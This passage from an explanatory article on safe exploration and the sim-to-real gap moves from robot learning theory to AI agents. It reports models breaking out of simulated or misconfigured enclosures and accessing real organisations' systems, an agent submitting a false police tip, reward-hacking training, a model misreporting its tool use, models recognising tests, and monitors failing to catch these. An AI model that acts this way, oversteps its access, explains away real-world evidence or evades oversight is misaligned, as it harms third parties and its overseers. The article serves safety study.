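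A poor simulator makes Dejavu slower because its tests need more data. The amount a test needs depends on the slack, which is the difference between the candidate's real cost and the limit. When random variation between runs is the main difficulty, this amount is roughly proportional to 1/slack². If the limit is 5, a candidate with a real cost of 3 has a slack of 2. If an optimistic simulator instead produces a candidate with a real cost of 4, the slack is 1, and the test needs about four times as much data. Tangri and Calliess prove that a larger sim-to-real gap lowers a candidate's guaranteed slack, which raises the bound on the data required.

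Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million steps in the running environment, which would take a physical robot 53 hours of continuous operation at 50 steps a second. The initial policy took about 0.26 million of those steps while the researchers checked it, and a policy already judged safe took the rest.

### A theoretical limit

All these methods leave something untried. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that under broad assumptions, no system can eventually learn to act as well as possible in every environment while staying safe.

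Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This is a weak requirement, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as the trap allows. The environment never resets, and the main assumption, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever.

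By the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could normally destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

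The proof uses the fact that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some plan 100 times and gained nothing. Its experience still can't rule out an environment where the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment must therefore keep trying forever. If each attempt has even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will, by the same arithmetic as in the epsilon-greedy example.

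The theorem gives no estimate of how soon the destruction comes. It also doesn't apply to a frozen policy or to a drone that never goes below 22 m, because neither is asymptotically optimal. They may never find a better way to act, but the added safety is often worth it. Knowledge from a simulator or a person can also help a system avoid this result, because the proof applies only to an agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance.

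### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best. They prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that rewards far in the future count for little.

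In a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, the mentor makes only exploration safe, so an action that Mentee wrongly believes to be good can still lead to disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that training in a controlled setting is not enough for sufficiently general agents, which will inevitably meet new situations in use. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving the whole period. This is much more demanding than maximising the average, since an agent that is 99.9%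 safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

At any step, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never observes how risky an action was. Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalisation", meaning that using the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L.

Their first result is that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor questions at a rate that never falls to zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. This is because the mentor's behaviour can be too complicated to learn from occasional questions.

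The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn, and that the agent knows this class. As the number of steps grows, both the rate of asking and the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's then go to zero. "Simple enough" has two possible meanings:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means that even the worst sequence of situations can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner.
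- The class has a finite VC dimension, which limits how many situations it can sort in every possible way, and the situations arrive with some randomness instead of being chosen exactly by an adversary.

A rule such as "brake when the wall is closer than d", where d is unknown, meets the second condition but not the first. An adversary could keep choosing distances closer and closer to d, but random distances will seldom fall that near it.

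The agent ends up about as safe as its mentor. In this model the mentor answers immediately, but the person watching the drone needs 1.5 s to respond, and a policy that acts 50 times a second will have taken 75 actions by then. The policy would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation early enough to hover while it waits for an answer, and hovering would have to be safe.

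## AI agents on computers, and more capable systems

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or email. An agent can wait for a person's answer more easily than a drone, which has to stay in the air while it waits. But some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are just as hard to undo. Developers therefore train and test agents in practice environments made of imitation tools, copied websites and isolated computers. These environments serve the same purpose as a robot's simulator and can be inaccurate in similar ways.

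### Where practice differs from real use

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the performance gap between practice and real use to four parts of a Markov decision process: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the environment responds and what earns reward.

Most practice requests are in English, but real users write in many languages. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls when the request was in English and 28.5% when it was in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but entered a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

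In simulation, each tool usually has a distinct purpose. A real company may have two tools with the same name, one of them with a blank or wrong description, and an agent that chooses tools by name may pick the wrong one.

A simulated tool returns correct results immediately, while a real one may time out or return only part of the data. If a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, an agent that tries again will pay twice.

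The reward in a practice run typically depends only on whether the agent got the right result. Real use also takes time and money, so an agent trained this way may choose a tool with a hidden fee when a free one would do.

The paper mainly sets out a research agenda, so it gives figures only for the language example. It recommends domain randomisation, with varied timeouts, typing errors and misleading tool names. As with the wet floor, this helps only if someone thinks to vary the right conditions.

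Unreliable tools can create safety problems, even though most of these failures look minor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when an agent can't complete a task, it often looks for another way, which makes it more likely to go beyond what its instructions allow.

Flawed rewards can do even more damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments where cheating was possible. The resulting model was willing to do harm to succeed at a task. In simulated cybersecurity scenarios, it broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked simulated outside systems. The model behaved much less badly before this training. A robot that exploits a simulator's error learns a bad way of walking, but this model seems to have learned something more general. Faulty environments are also common. When Anthropic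 froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid inventing practice situations by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Their method works as follows:

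1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model, which is not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
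5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Some kinds were forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and others were misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

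In 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations chosen because they caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

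The sizes were less reliable. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, previous model | Forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The forecast was too low for six of the nine kinds of forbidden content that the usual tests also cover, and too high for two. Robot simulators err in the same direction as the low forecasts, making policies look better than they are.

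The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers blame differences between the replay system and the real one. To check, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which rules out changes in what users ask as the cause, and most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect replica of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

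A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but was no better overall. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This partly supports the method, because large changes matter most for safety, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change.

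The team registered only the first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the method and registered a second set before looking at the real results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures.

Replay also misses rare events. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. A service with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

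### Imitating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the new model only has to write a reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on what the earlier ones changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. It could often run a command on the copied code and report the actual result instead of predicting it.

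To test how convincing the simulation was, the researchers showed a detector based on GPT-5.4 two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated. A perfect simulation would fool the detector half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

This is an impressive result, but the detector, GPT-5.4, was no more capable than the imitating model, and a stronger detector might find differences it missed. The detector also compared whole sessions from outside, while an agent in the middle of a session can run a command just to see whether the answer makes sense.

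In a related experiment, GPT-5.2 read records of its own behaviour and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. Replay therefore removes most of the clues, at least for ordinary conversations.

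### When practice reached the real world

A practice environment also has to be sealed off from real systems, or mistakes made in it can have real consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

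The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public versions. The company said those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Such incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious.

At first, the company treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that reading after a closer study, which found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. The details differed:

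- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, though in most reruns it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence against this. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took harmful actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

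There is only weak evidence that practising in simulation taught these models that harm doesn't count. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning in some training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

In a simulation meant to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident safely, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't establish what they would do if they thought it was real.

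Another incident involved no false description of the environment. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The harm was small, but the set-up was close to exploration without limits, because the agent acted on pages that nobody had checked and some of their forms had real recipients.

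Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and several others, all with "minimal real-world impact" so far. The company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The cut-off is to last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models, its most capable ones, reach the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists containment in isolated environments as its protection during research.

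Working offline should prevent most accidents like these, but an agent that has never used the live web will encounter more unfamiliar things after release. The sim-to-real gap may therefore grow, and good imitations of tools and websites become more important. The isolation can also fail. OpenAI had disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to make sure each task can be solved. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies if the environment differs from what the testers thought.

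### Tests and real power

Miles's argument applies even if the AI deceives no one. A robot that misjudges a wet floor isn't hiding anything, and a better simulator would reveal the error. Some writers make the stronger claim that no simulation can settle how a very capable AI will behave once it has real power.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the King Lear problem in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Lear's daughters flatter him while he holds the throne and turn on him after he gives it up. An AI might likewise behave well while people can correct it, but that would be poor evidence of how it would behave once they can't. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can test an AI only before it is powerful enough to overwhelm them, but their methods have to work afterwards. If the methods fail then, the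 developers may not survive to try again.

One concern is that an AI recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would misuse power, and that a safe AI passes every test. If the tests are independent and each has a 20% chance of exposing a dangerous AI, ten passes reduce the probability that the AI is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%. If a dangerous AI would recognise and pass every test, the probability stays at 10% however many tests the AI passes.

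GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on traditional tests makes it easy to imagine the second case, an AI that behaves well only in tests. The replay results are more encouraging, since a model that can't tell a test from real use can't limit its bad behaviour to real use. The 2026 incidents don't fit the second case, because the models did harm in what they described as a test. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

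The other version doesn't require deception. Real power gives an AI options that it didn't have in the test, and nobody, possibly including the AI, knows what it would do with them. Replaying past conversations can't easily fill this gap, because in none of them was an AI in charge of a power grid or an army. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old conversations may not reveal risks from a model's new abilities to act. This version is closer to Miles's argument, except that the simulator leaves out the AI's own power, and the first real trial may be irreversible.

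Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, offers a partial reply in *Testbed Evals* (2023). If developers can't directly test whether a powerful AI is safe, they can test their methods for building and evaluating AI systems on similar problems where they can check the answer. For example, they might train a model to misbehave and see whether their monitoring catches it.

Anthropic's study of the incidents contains a small test of this kind, because the company already knew that the models had done harm. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. This is useful to know before anything worse happens. But a method that works on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, so testbeds have a sim-to-real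 gap of their own. Testbeds weaken the claim that we can learn nothing from testing about an AI with real power, but they don't give the assurance that Yudkowsky and Soares think is necessary.

### Exploring on purpose

The classic safe exploration problem concerns accidents, such as those that epsilon-greedy exploration causes. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, raised a further problem in *Safe Exploration and Corrigibility* (2019). In more advanced systems, the policy itself increasingly learns how to explore. What the system tries then depends on its goals, so making its exploration safe partly requires giving it the right ones.

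An agent that explores deliberately, unlike one that explores at random, might prefer a dangerous experiment if it would reveal something useful, such as where the agent's enclosure is weak or whether anyone is watching. Counting accidents during training could miss this preference, because the agent may have no reason to run such experiments until it can benefit from them.

Unlike a simpler frozen policy, a language model with frozen weights can still deliberately investigate its surroundings during a task and use what it learns. The research model that tested whether its internet was real did this while its weights were frozen.

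Some deliberate exploration is useful to the developer. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have a model try to escape the test environment before the evaluation starts, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt takes place offline, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second enclosure. This applies bounded exploration to an AI agent, and it depends on the outer enclosure holding if the inner one fails.
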